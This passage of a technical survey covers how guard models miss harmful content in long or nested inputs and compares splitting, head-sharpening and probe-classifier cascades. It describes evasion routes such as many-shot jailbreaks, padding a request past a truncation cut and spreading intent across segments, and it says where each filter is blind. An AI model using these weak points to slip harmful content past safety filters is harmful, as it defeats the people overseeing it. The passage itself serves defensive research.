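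The factor of 0.5 is a convention, since the real balance between attention and the residual connection varies. Rollout also leaves out the size of the value vectors. To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation between this effect and attention was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment task, where they compared attention with another measure of importance, no method's correlation exceeded 0.14.

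Their second method, attention flow, treats weights as the capacities of pipes. A series of pipes carries only as much as its narrowest one, so four weights of 0.3 in a row carry 0.3, or 0.15 after the residual correction. Flow's correlation on the verb task was 0.70, almost the same as rollout's. The test therefore does not show that shares multiply from level to level, and the result falls to 0.0081 only if they do. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also points out that the evaluation lacked a measure of relevance independent of the model.

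Rollout also needs correcting before a tester can apply it to most guard models. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, which biases rollout towards the beginning of the input. Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising for this bias. They did not vary nesting depth, so their results don't show whether information moves through containers one level at a time.

### The theory of nested brackets

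Theorists often study nesting with strings of brackets. A string such as ( [ ] ) is correct if every closing bracket matches the most recent one still open. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads cannot check such strings at every length and depth.

The proof is easiest to follow for hard attention, in which each head takes information only from the token with the highest score:

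1. For any such transformer, Hahn shows how to fix some of the brackets so that they capture the attention of the heads, layer by layer.
2. The output then depends on at most *c* of the remaining brackets, where *c* does not grow with the length of the string.
3. In a long enough string, the brackets that the transformer ignores can determine whether everything matches, so it must misjudge some strings.

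A similar proof covers nested negation. A contract might ban staff from sharing files, except with auditors, unless the files contain medical data. Each exception reverses the rule it applies to, so whether the contract allows the innermost case depends on whether the number of exceptions is odd or even.

Finding a single forbidden symbol is much easier. A hard-attention head can attend to the symbol wherever it appears, and the transformer can then reject the string. An openly harmful sentence is similar, since a model can recognise it without interpreting its containers. The model may still misjudge whether the containers present the sentence as an instruction or an example.

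Length causes a separate difficulty with ordinary softmax. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes another of Hahn's results, that when changing one symbol can change the answer, a transformer's confidence falls towards 50% as the string grows. But Chiang and Cholak also constructed a transformer that solves the odd-or-even problem perfectly. They could bring its confidence arbitrarily close to certainty by adding layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each token's vector.

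Hahn's limit on brackets also matters less when nesting has a maximum depth. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) constructed a hard-attention transformer that checks brackets up to depth *D* with *D* + 1 layers, so five layers are enough for depth four. They also built a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention that generates such strings. Transformers they trained on strings of limited depth remained almost perfectly accurate on longer ones.

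Real prompts are seldom deeply nested. Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, examined prompt templates from GitHub projects. Of 606 templates that specified a structured output format, 411 had at least one nested level, but only 25 reached depth three or more. Documents and code can be nested more deeply than these output formats.

A construction shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) compared trained networks with and without a marker at the start of the string. The marker helped with longer strings and deeper nesting. Even with the marker, accuracy on long strings with two kinds of bracket was only 58.82%, and the network without it failed completely. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) notes that Hahn's limits and the constructions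 of Yao and colleagues do not contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of model.

### How language models cope with deeper tasks

Language models generally do worse on more deeply nested tasks. However, most of the evidence comes from tests that have them write nested text, whereas a guard model mainly has to read it.

IFHierBench consists of 600 requests for structured answers, with 150 at each depth from 0 to 3. At depth 2, for example, a prompt might ask for a document with a certain section, which must contain a list whose items have at most 15 words. A program checks each constraint in the part of the answer to which it applies. Mao and Chen tested seven models, including these three:

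| Model and measure | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all constraints in a prompt met | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5, individual constraints met | 95.2% | 59.8% | 59.7% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all constraints in a prompt met | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, individual constraints met | 93.0% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all constraints in a prompt met | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
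| Gemini 3 Flash, individual constraints met | 80.4% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 7.9% |

For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the share of individual constraints met hardly changed between depths 1 and 3, while the share of fully correct answers kept falling. Deeper prompts probably contain more constraints, and each one is another chance to fail. If a model met each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of them in 73% of prompts with three constraints and 35% of prompts with ten, whatever their depth.

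The large drop at depth 1 partly reflects the scoring. If a model omits a section or writes unreadable JSON, every constraint inside it counts as failed. GPT-5.5 passed between 82% and 98% of its checks on the five constraint types that were hardest across all seven models, but met only 65.3% of constraints overall. Omitted sections and unreadable JSON could explain much of that gap. Gemini's results suggest that it often missed the outer structure and therefore failed every constraint inside it.

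Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, tested much deeper nesting. They gave models the grammar of an invented programming language, with meaningless strings as keywords, and asked them to turn instructions into nested loops and conditions. Xiaomi's Mimo-V2-flash, the one model that they tested at several depths, had these results when it could reason before answering:

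| Maximum depth | Valid syntax | Correct structure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.0% | 39.0% |
| 10 | 21.5% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 0.5% |

Deeper programs were probably longer too, because every added block contains at least one statement. Li and colleagues do not describe controlling for length. Breadth also mattered, since removing all "else" branches at depth 10 raised the share of correct structures from 9% to 15%. *HiBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that tasks on hierarchical data became harder as either depth or breadth increased.

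Li and colleagues also asked models just to judge whether a given program followed the grammar, which is closer to a guard model's job. At depth 10, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B judged 92% of programs correctly, though it wrote valid code for only 40% of the instructions. Tests of code writing may therefore exaggerate how badly some models read nested text. Other models did much worse at judging, and several were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers did not report judgments at other depths.

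*Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on converting descriptions into data formats such as JSON, comparing simple records with nested ones. Beyond three levels of nesting, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.93 to 0.69 on accurate content. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost 67.6% of its score, while DeepSeek-V3.1 lost about 24%. An output that the checking program could not read scored zero, so one missing bracket could lower a score as much as losing all the content. The scores therefore don't show how much of the nested information the models had understood.

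### Depth at a constant length

Zhang and colleagues held length constant, so their experiments are better evidence that depth has a separate effect. They first trained small transformers on nested plans in which each opening bracket starts a subgoal and each closing bracket ends one. The model had to name the subgoal that each closing bracket ended. Every plan had 48 subgoals and 194 tokens, whatever its depth.

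The depth that a model could handle depended mainly on its training. Models trained on plans up to depth 2 solved at least half of the plans up to depth 2, but no deeper. Models trained up to depth 8 did so up to depths between 9 and 12. Varying the number of layers from 2 to 12 had no systematic effect, although the paper's theory assumes that the number of layers limits how much nesting a model can resolve in one pass. This suggests that a guard model trained mostly on flat conversations might do badly on nested documents even if its architecture could handle them.

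The second experiment tested 11 general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt listed simple functions, some of which called others and added a small number to the result. To answer a question at depth 8, the model had to work through a chain of eight functions. Comment lines kept the prompt the same length at every depth. The models could write only a few tokens, so they could not reason in writing before answering.

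| Chain depth | Accuracy with one call | Accuracy with one level per call, eight models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88–1.00 | The same task |
| 4 | at most 0.52 | Not stated |
| 8 | at most 0.15 | 0.43–0.99 |

The last column covers the Qwen, Phi and Mistral models. It shows results when a program worked outwards from the innermost function and passed each result to a fresh call. Errors could still build up from call to call, so accumulated errors alone cannot explain why a single call did so much worse. Three OLMo-2 models gained little from splitting the work across calls and reached only 0.04–0.06 at depth 8.

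Trouble finding the right functions seems to explain little of the failure. When Zhang and colleagues added the order of the calls to the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.09 on average across depths. The models seem to have had more trouble carrying out many dependent steps in one pass. The functions were on separate lines, and none enclosed another, so the experiment tests the effect of adding steps without adding layers of containers.

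A guard model that gives its verdict as a single token faces a similar limit when it must combine several headings and exceptions. But its task involves no arithmetic, and it can often recognise harm without resolving every level, so the results from the 11 models cannot be used to predict how far its recall would fall. Guard models that reason in writing can spread the steps over many tokens. Reasoning raised Mimo-V2-flash's share of valid programs at depth 2 from 9.5% to 42%, but it did not prevent the decline at greater depths.

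### An experiment for guard models

The guard-model studies described so far did not vary nesting depth, and no published experiment appears to have done so while holding length and the share of harmful content constant. The claim that nesting dilutes attention more than the same amount of flat text is therefore an inference.

To test the effect of nesting separately from length, a researcher could take 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless passages and surround each with harmless filler to make inputs of 4,096 words. At that length, the models in LongGuard caught about 45% of harmful passages on average, so recall would have room to rise or fall. Each passage would appear at nesting depths of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, always at the same position in the input.

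Every input would also contain the same eight containers, all enclosing the passage at depth 8 and all placed elsewhere in the filler at depth 0. This would keep the number of wrapper tokens constant, along with the length and the harmful share. To test distance separately, the researcher could keep the depth fixed and move filler from outside the containers to the space between their headings and the passage, without changing the passage's position in the input.

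Testing the steps of interpretation requires two kinds of container. Neutral containers, such as numbered folders, leave a passage's meaning unchanged. The second kind would present its contents as instructions, quotations or examples to avoid, so the correct verdict would depend on the headings. Human reviewers would have to relabel inputs that use the second kind, because a container can make a harmful passage harmless. Boman recommends similar controls for tests of nested sentences, including matched templates and nesting depths that were not in the model's training data.

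The researcher would measure recall, the false-positive rate and the last token's attention to the passage at each depth. The main results would point to different explanations:

| Result with length and harmful share constant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Recall stays level as depth increases | Nesting matters mainly through added length |
| Recall falls when the headings are further from the passage | Distance between related parts |
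| Accuracy falls with depth only when containers affect the meaning | Too many steps of interpretation |
| Recall and attention to the passage both fall with depth, even in neutral containers | Dilution specific to nesting |

With 1,000 harmful passages at each depth, a recall of 45% would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Using the same passages at every depth would make differences in recall easier to detect.

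If recall and attention both fell with depth, the researcher would still have to show that the drop in attention caused the drop in recall. One test would be to amplify attention to the passage at each depth, as Chen and colleagues did in long inputs. If recall at depth 8 returned to its level at depth 0, lost attention would be a good explanation. If recall stayed low, the model would probably have trouble interpreting the containers.

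## Splitting the input and sharpening attention

If a guard model misses a harmful clause because the surrounding text draws its attention, a developer can give the model less text at a time or make some attention heads favour the clause more strongly. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on the six guard models whose attention they had measured. Neither method needs training, and both recovered part of the lost detection. Splitting the text recovered more, but it caused more false alarms and brought back the weakness of judging parts separately.

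### Cutting the text into segments

Chunked detection is the component rule with segments of a fixed length. It cuts an input of *L* words into

*N* = ⌈ *L* / *W* ⌉

segments of *W* words each, with no overlap and a shorter segment at the end if necessary. The guard model judges each segment by itself, and the filter flags the input if any verdict is "unsafe". Because the method needs only the verdicts, it also works with a commercial service whose internals the developer cannot see.

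With *W* = 256, the 24,000-word contract becomes 94 segments, and its 60-word harmful clause rises from 0.25% of the text to 23% of the segment that contains it. Smaller segments raise this share, but they create more chances for false alarms and more boundaries that could cut the clause in two.

Chen and colleagues tried segments of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words and compared them by F1 score, where *P* is precision and *R* is recall:

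F1 = 2*PR* / ( *P* + *R* ).

On average, segments of 128 words worked best for inputs of 1,024 to 16,384 words, and segments of 256 words worked best for inputs of 32,768 words. Segment length made little difference, however. For the longest inputs, F1 was between 76.1 and 78.1 for all four segment lengths, compared with 40.2 without splitting. For inputs of 256 words, where there is little dilution to correct, every segment length gave a slightly lower F1 than the unmodified models.

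### Sharpening selected heads

When Chen and colleagues amplified attention to harmful passages in their earlier experiment, they knew where each passage was. A working filter does not. Head sharpening therefore changes the softmax temperature, a number θ that divides every attention score:

*a*ⱼ = exp( *s*ⱼ / θ ) / ( exp( *s*₁ / θ ) + … + exp( *s*ₙ / θ ) ).

A temperature below 1 widens all the gaps between scores. For one target among equal distractors, an attention margin of *m* becomes *m*/θ. With a margin of 5 and 32,768 tokens, the effect is as follows:

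| Temperature | Effective margin | Target's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.0 | 0.0045 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 0.0078 |
| 0.7 | 7.1 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 16.7 | 0.998 |

This helps only if the head already scores the harmful text highest. If one harmless token scores 1 point above the target, it gets 2.7 times the target's weight at the normal temperature and 28 times at a temperature of 0.3.

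For this reason, Chen and colleagues sharpened only the 1%, 5% or 10% of heads that most consistently favoured harmful passages over filler. This choice also avoids heads with attention sinks, which are tokens, often at the start of the input, that take most of the weight whatever the text is about. Sharpening those heads would send even more attention to the sinks. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason for not sharpening the whole network, but they do not report trying it.

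The best temperature was 0.5 at every length, usually when applied to 10% of the heads. A temperature of 0.1 in the same heads sharpened attention too much, lowering F1 from 82.7 to 79.0 on 256-word inputs.

Sharpening seems to have helped more than the earlier amplification. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to 5% of the heads raised F1 by 11 to 13 points at the three greatest lengths, while amplification raised recall by at most 6.4 points. The comparison is rough because F1 and recall are different measures. Sharpening may have helped more because amplification changed only what the last token attended to, while the temperature applies to every token in the selected heads, including earlier tokens that may pass information about the harmful text to the last one.

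### A routing table for the settings

Since the best setting varies with length, Chen and colleagues built a routing table for each guard model and each method. The table has 16 cells, one for each combination of the eight input lengths and the two kinds of text, prompts and responses. They used 70% of their harmful and harmless passages to find the setting with the highest F1 in each cell, and "change nothing" was one of the options. In use, the filter works in three steps:

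1. The unmodified guard model reads the whole input. If it answers "unsafe", the filter flags the input and stops.
2. Otherwise, the filter looks up the setting for the input's length and kind.
3. If the table says to change nothing, the input passes. If not, the guard model judges it again with splitting or sharpening, and this second verdict is final.

The table contributed little. Over five test sets, the average score with splitting was 61.8 without any repair, 82.2 with the single best segment length for each model, and 83.6 with the full routing procedure. A developer who chose one sensible segment length would get most of the benefit.

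### Results for the six guard models

Chen and colleagues tested the routed methods on the remaining 30% of their passages and on four other sets. One consists of many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Another places a harmful request in harmless text written by a language model. The last two extend replies from existing benchmarks with Wikipedia text. The scores are means for the six models:

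| Test set | Measure | Unmodified | Splitting | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongGuard's own test | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Many-shot jailbreaks | Recall | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Request in generated text | Recall | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Extended replies, Qwen3Guard's benchmark | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Extended replies, ReasoningShield's benchmark | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

Splitting raised the scores by an average of 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6. Splitting helped most where dilution had lowered scores the most. On LongGuard's own test, the unmodified models' F1 fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768. With routed splitting, it fell only from 85.0 to 79.4 over the same range.

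An F1 of 76.4 is only about 3 points higher than a filter would score by flagging every input. Because 58% of the inputs in this test are harmful, such a filter would have a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 73.3. The unmodified models did worse than that on average, and sharpening did only slightly better. On the longest inputs, the best single sharpening setting reached 56.2, well below what flagging everything would score.

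The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Guard model | Average gain from splitting | Average gain from sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V3 | 40.0 | 26.8 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 40.0 | 28.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.4 | 11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| PolyGuard | −0.1 | 1.3 |

Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard gained almost nothing. They already had the highest F1 on LongGuard's test, at about 80, and caught nearly all the many-shot jailbreaks. PolyGuard also wrongly flags many harmless texts even without splitting. Its F1 rose by 2.1 points on LongGuard's test but fell on both sets of extended replies. Qwen3Guard's scores on those two sets were identical with and without routed splitting, which suggests that its table specified no change for long replies.

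Most of YuFeng-XGuard's gain from splitting came from one test, the many-shot jailbreaks. Without splitting, the filter caught only 10.6% of them, because the invented dialogues disrupted its output format and 88.1% of its answers contained no readable verdict. Splitting raised its recall to 100%. Excluding this test, its average gain would be 6 points. A service that blocked every input without a readable verdict would have stopped most of these jailbreaks even without splitting.

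### False alarms from 64 segments

If a guard model wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, the false-positive rate for an input of *N* segments is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

An input of 32,768 words contains 64 segments of 512 words. A false-positive rate of 1% per segment becomes 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47% per input, and a rate of 0.1% becomes about 6%. To keep the rate at 1% per input, the model could wrongly flag only about one harmless segment in 6,400. The next table compares this calculation with the average false-positive rate that Chen and colleagues measured in the six models:

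| Words per segment | Segments | Calculated, 0.1% per segment | Calculated, 1% per segment | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 6% | 47% | 34.9% |
| 256 | 128 | 12% | 72% | 45.4% |
| 128 | 256 | 23% | 92% | 57.7% |
| 64 | 512 | 40% | 99% | 75.5% |

Without splitting, the same models wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless inputs of this length, so splitting into 64 segments roughly doubled the false alarms.

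When a 256-word input formed a single segment, the models wrongly flagged 14.2%. If 64 independent segments each had that rate, a long input would produce a false alarm almost every time, but the measured rate was 34.9%. Differences in what the segments contain can explain the gap. A short input consists largely of a harmless passage from a safety benchmark, and some of those benchmarks collect innocent requests that look dangerous. In a long input, nearly all the segments contain only encyclopedia text. If one segment has a 14.2% chance of a false alarm, the other 63 each need a rate of only about 0.4% to produce the measured 34.9%.

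Even a false-positive rate of 0.4% may be too low an estimate for real documents, because Chen and colleagues had screened their filler with guard models, and nobody screens a contract or a code repository that way before a filter reads it. Llama Prompt Guard 2 had a false-positive rate of 71% on ServiceNow's split agent workflows, which shows how high the rate can get on unscreened text.

With the routing table, the false-positive rate over all lengths rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with splitting and to 21.9% with sharpening. The published F1 and precision imply that recall rose from roughly 53% to 84% with splitting and 71% with sharpening. If 100 out of 100,000 inputs were harmful, splitting would catch about 30 more of them but wrongly flag about 12,500 more harmless inputs, or around 400 for each additional harmful one caught. Sharpening would catch about 18 more, with around 300 additional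 false alarms for each. The paper reports that precision hardly changed, but most inputs in its test set are harmful. In the example above, fewer than 1 in 300 flagged inputs would be harmful, with or without splitting.

On the two sets of extended replies, sharpening lowered the false-positive rate, in one case from 24.9% to 15.8%. The second run can never withdraw a flag from the first, so it probably lowered the rate by replacing some unreadable verdicts, which count as false alarms on harmless texts, with a readable "safe".

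### The cost in tokens

Chen and colleagues measured how many tokens the guard models processed, compared with a single run on the original input:

| Input length in words | Splitting | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.44 | 1.48 |
| 1,024 | 1.97 | 1.55 |
| 4,096 | 2.86 | 1.65 |
| 32,768 | 2.94 | 1.76 |

Sharpening itself adds no tokens. The extra tokens come from reading the input a second time whenever the first run does not flag it. At 32,768 words, the unmodified models flagged about 23% of the test inputs, so about 77% needed a second run. This matches the measured token use of 1.76 times that of a single run. In ordinary traffic, nearly all inputs are harmless and a usable filter would pass nearly all of them, so token use would be close to double that of a single run.

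Splitting uses more tokens because the guard model needs its instructions again for every segment. By the same reasoning, the split run at 32,768 words uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the original input, and the total for both runs in ordinary traffic would be about 3.5 times. A developer could save one reading of the input by skipping the first run, but would then miss any harm that only the whole-input check catches.

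Splitting a long input takes less computation than the token count suggests. The number of comparisons an attention head makes between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, so splitting a text into 64 equal segments cuts the comparisons to about one sixty-fourth, not counting the repeated instructions. The model can also process the segments in parallel.

### What splitting cannot find

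All these tests keep each harmful passage in one piece before splitting. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) does the same. It compares whole-input checks with checks on 300-word chunks by placing each of 94 harmful texts second among four passages, the other three harmless. Even the many-shot jailbreaks, whose harmful material extends through the whole prompt, consist of dialogues that are each openly harmful. The 100% recall on those prompts therefore doesn't measure detection of distributed intent.

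Splitting alone brings back the limit of part-level rules, which can miss harm spread across several parts. If a reply gives a patient's postcode in the third segment and the birth date in the fortieth, each segment can look harmless even to an accurate guard model. Splitting can also separate a passage from the heading that explains it, so a quoted threat may look real without its heading, "Fraudulent messages to report".

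The routing procedure is less exposed to the first problem because the guard model reads the whole input before any splitting. It flags an input if

*f*(*x*) ≥ τ or max( *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ) ) ≥ τ.

This keeps whatever the whole-input check can catch, though dilution still weakens that check. In the tests, keeping the first verdict improved the average score by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, but the tests included no cases of distributed intent, where the first verdict would matter most.

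Sharpening leaves all the text in view, so it does not create the same blind spot. However, Chen and colleagues chose the heads for their stronger attention to passages that are harmful by themselves. Sharpening those heads could draw attention away from scattered clues that look harmless individually, but no one has tested this.

### Overlapping segments

Splitting a text into segments can also cut a harmful passage in two. With 256-word segments, this happens to a randomly placed 80-word passage about 31% of the time. The larger piece still contains at least half of the passage, but it may lack the words that make the meaning clear.

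Overlapping segments solve this problem for short passages. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) describes the usual method, a sliding window of *K* tokens that moves forward by a stride of *S* tokens, so that neighbouring windows share *K* − *S* tokens. Every passage of up to

*K* − *S* + 1

tokens then fits completely inside at least one window. The same arithmetic works in words. With windows of 512 words and a stride of 256, every passage of up to 257 words stays whole somewhere. An input of 32,768 words needs 127 windows instead of 64, which nearly doubles the cost. With a false-positive rate of 1% per window, the calculated rate per input rises from 47% to 72%, although the true increase is probably smaller because neighbouring windows share half their text and will often make the same mistake.

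*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open guard model, recommends this method for inputs longer than the model's window and flags an input if any window is unsafe. According to the report, most guard models have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. If a filter cuts off the rest, an attacker can use harmless text to push a harmful request past the cut. Sliding windows prevent this because they cover the whole input. They offer little protection against a second attack the report names, which spreads a request so that each region looks safe, because each window can then look safe too.

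Overlapping windows can keep related text together only if it fits in one window. Two facts 1,000 words apart will never share a 512-word window, whatever the stride. Larger windows would connect more distant facts but bring back dilution. A filter could instead judge every pair of segments together, but 64 segments make 2,016 pairs. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% per pair would flag about 87% of harmless inputs if the errors were independent. Connecting facts scattered across three segments would require judging 41,664 combinations.

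### Why lower temperatures help in some tests and hurt in others

Two other studies also lowered the attention temperature, with results that seem to conflict:

| Study | Models and task | Heads changed | Temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six guard models labelling long inputs | Selected 1–10% | 0.1–0.7 | F1 rose from 64.9 to 76.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Four chat models facing jailbreaks | No selection described | Mostly 0.2–0.4 | Successful attacks fell from 100% to 51% |
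| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B answering questions from long texts | No selection described | 0.9 | Accuracy fell |

Hu and colleagues wanted to restore the attention to a harmful request that chat models lose during a jailbreak. Their method reshapes attention within the prompt but keeps the prompt's total share of attention constant while the model writes its reply. They tested it on jailbreaks that had all worked on the unmodified models. On 805 ordinary prompts, the method slightly lowered the rate at which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the models' replies to those of an older OpenAI model, from 83.2% to 80.7%.

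Attacks may succeed less often even if the models recognise no more harm. Hu and colleagues suggest two ways the defence may work. Attention may return to the harmful request and trigger a refusal, or it may concentrate on the jailbreak text, so that the model loses track of the request and fails to answer it. Either outcome protects a chat model, but a guard model that lost track of the request would miss the harm. Attacks chosen because they worked on the original model may also fail after almost any change to it. In a fairer test, with new attacks optimised against each modified model, the average success rate still fell from 42% at the normal temperature to 23% at 0.2. Most of that improvement came from the two models easiest to attack.

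Losing track of relevant text cannot help a question-answering model. Gao and colleagues lowered the attention temperature in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.9 and found that it answered fewer questions correctly at every proportion of hard distractors. They argue that the model learned to work at a temperature of 1, so changing it afterwards disrupts later calculations even if attention moves towards the right passage. The possible benefit was also small. Hard distractors scored about 2.5 below the answer passage. A temperature of 0.9 widens that gap to about 2.8, which increases the passage's advantage over each hard-distractor token by only about a third.

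Hu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, and its replies to ordinary prompts got only slightly worse at a much lower temperature. The difference may lie in the task, since most everyday prompts are short and do not require the model to find one fact among thousands of words. The methods also differ. As written, the defence changes only how the model attends to the prompt while generating a reply, whereas the formula in the question-answering test applies to every token, including those in the input.

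Head selection probably explains much of the contrast with LongGuard. *AdaRoPE* (2026) let each head in a language model learn its own temperature schedule. Most heads sharpened moderately as the text grew, a few sharpened strongly, and others stayed broad and seemed to summarise the whole input. Lowering the temperature in every head would interfere with those broad heads. *DySCO*, which scales attention while a model writes its answer, also relies on a small set of heads, chosen because they attend to the text relevant to a question.

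*Learning to Focus* (2025) sets or learns a lower temperature during training, so the rest of the model can adapt to it, and reports significant gains on long inputs. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation of their result. But Chen and colleagues improved detection without retraining, so adaptation is not always necessary when only a few well-chosen heads change.

No single temperature is likely to suit every input. Hayase and Karakida (2026) prove in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the right amount of sharpening depends on how many competing tokens score close to the highest one, and Bruno and colleagues concluded much the same. Even so, the sharpening settings chosen on encyclopedia text helped in LongGuard's smaller test with other kinds of filler, raising F1 from 47.0 to 59.0 in conversations, from 67.9 to 76.5 in code and from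 57.4 to 67.9 in Chinese encyclopedia text. Splitting did better on all three, with F1 scores of 71.0, 80.0 and 74.1.

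## Combining cheap checks with fuller readings

Chen and colleagues' routing procedure gives a second reading to every input that passes the first, which is nearly every input in ordinary traffic. A cascade instead runs a low-compute check on everything and gives a second reading, one that takes more compute, only to the text the check flags. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tested cascades whose low-compute check uses the protected model's own calculations.

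### A light classifier in front of a strong one

Cunningham and colleagues began with two ordinary classifiers, both of which judge the prompt and the reply together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. The strong one is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the light one costs about a third as much to run. If *f*₁ is the light classifier and *f*₂ the strong one, the system blocks an exchange when

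*f*₁(*x*) ≥ τ₁ and *f*₂(*x*) ≥ τ₂.

The light classifier passes about 10% of traffic to the strong one. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 exchanges are harmful, and the light classifier passes on 95 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones. It would be useless as a filter by itself, because it would block all 9,990 harmless exchanges. If the strong classifier then flags 90 of the 95 and 1% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks only about 100 harmless ones. A false alarm from the light classifier uses some computation but doesn't inconvenience the user.

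A miss by the light classifier is more serious, because the strong classifier never reads that exchange. If the light classifier misses five of 100 harmful exchanges, even a perfect strong classifier could not raise recall above 95%. Anthropic therefore set the light classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal red-teaming, but new kinds of attack may score lower. The light classifier can also miss a harmful clause if harmless filler dilutes its attention. However, like the exchange classifier, the cascade gets more chances to catch harm as the reply grows.

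The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from the newer strong classifier, which used a third as much compute when run alone. The light classifier also limits what a cascade can save. If the strong classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the light classifier uses 1/3 of a unit and the strong classifier adds an average of 0.1. The light classifier therefore accounts for 77% of the cascade's 0.43 units. Sending fewer exchanges to the strong classifier would hardly help, so the next step was to reduce the compute used by the first check.

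### Reading the model's own activations

A linear probe is a very small classifier that reuses the main model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token. For token *t*, it computes a score and turns it into a probability of harm:

*z*ₜ = *v* · *h*ₜ + *b*, *p*ₜ = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−*z*ₜ) ).

Here *h*ₜ contains the token's activations from all layers, and training sets the weights *v* and the constant *b*. The activations include information from earlier tokens, so each *p*ₜ can serve as a score for the conversation up to that point. On a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

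Khatri and colleagues' probe ran in under a millisecond, while the guard models they cite took 4 to 1,430 milliseconds. They did not test it on jailbreaks. Their probe reads only the last token, whereas Anthropic's scores every token and can respond to a harmful passage where it occurs.

A single token can get a high score by accident. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

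*u*ₜ = ( *z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅ ) / 16.

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, which still indicates harmless text. Much larger windows worked less well. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

### Letting a harmless opening stay harmless

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the exchange as it unfolds. Suppose two conversations begin with the same question about a supplier contract, and only one goes on to a harmful request. If training gave every token its exchange's label, the shared opening would be labeled harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other. The probe would learn to give that opening a 0.5 probability of harm, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

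Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. The weight at each position is

*w*ₜ = exp( *u*ₜ / θ ) / ( sum of exp( *u*ⱼ / θ ) over all positions *j* ),

where the temperature θ is 1. In an exchange labelled harmful, the penalty at one position is −ln *p*ₜ, with *p*ₜ now calculated from the averaged score *u*ₜ. Suppose three positions in the opening score −4 and one after the harmful request scores 4. With equal weights, the average penalty is 3.02, nearly all of it from the opening. With the new weights it is 0.022, because the opening receives almost no weight. The probe can call the opening harmless and still change its verdict later.

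In a harmless exchange, the same rule gives most of the weight to the position that looks most harmful, so training heavily penalises confident false alarms. This suits a filter that reads a reply as the model writes it and stops the reply at the first flag.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the light classifier and almost as well as Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe's and Haiku's errors were also more independent of each other than those of the two ordinary classifiers, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The researchers cut these exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, which is shorter than our contract.

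### The production system

Anthropic's final design runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The verdict then depends on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is −0.15, so a strong enough classifier score can outweigh the probe's.

| | Exchange classifier | Light and strong classifiers | Production system |
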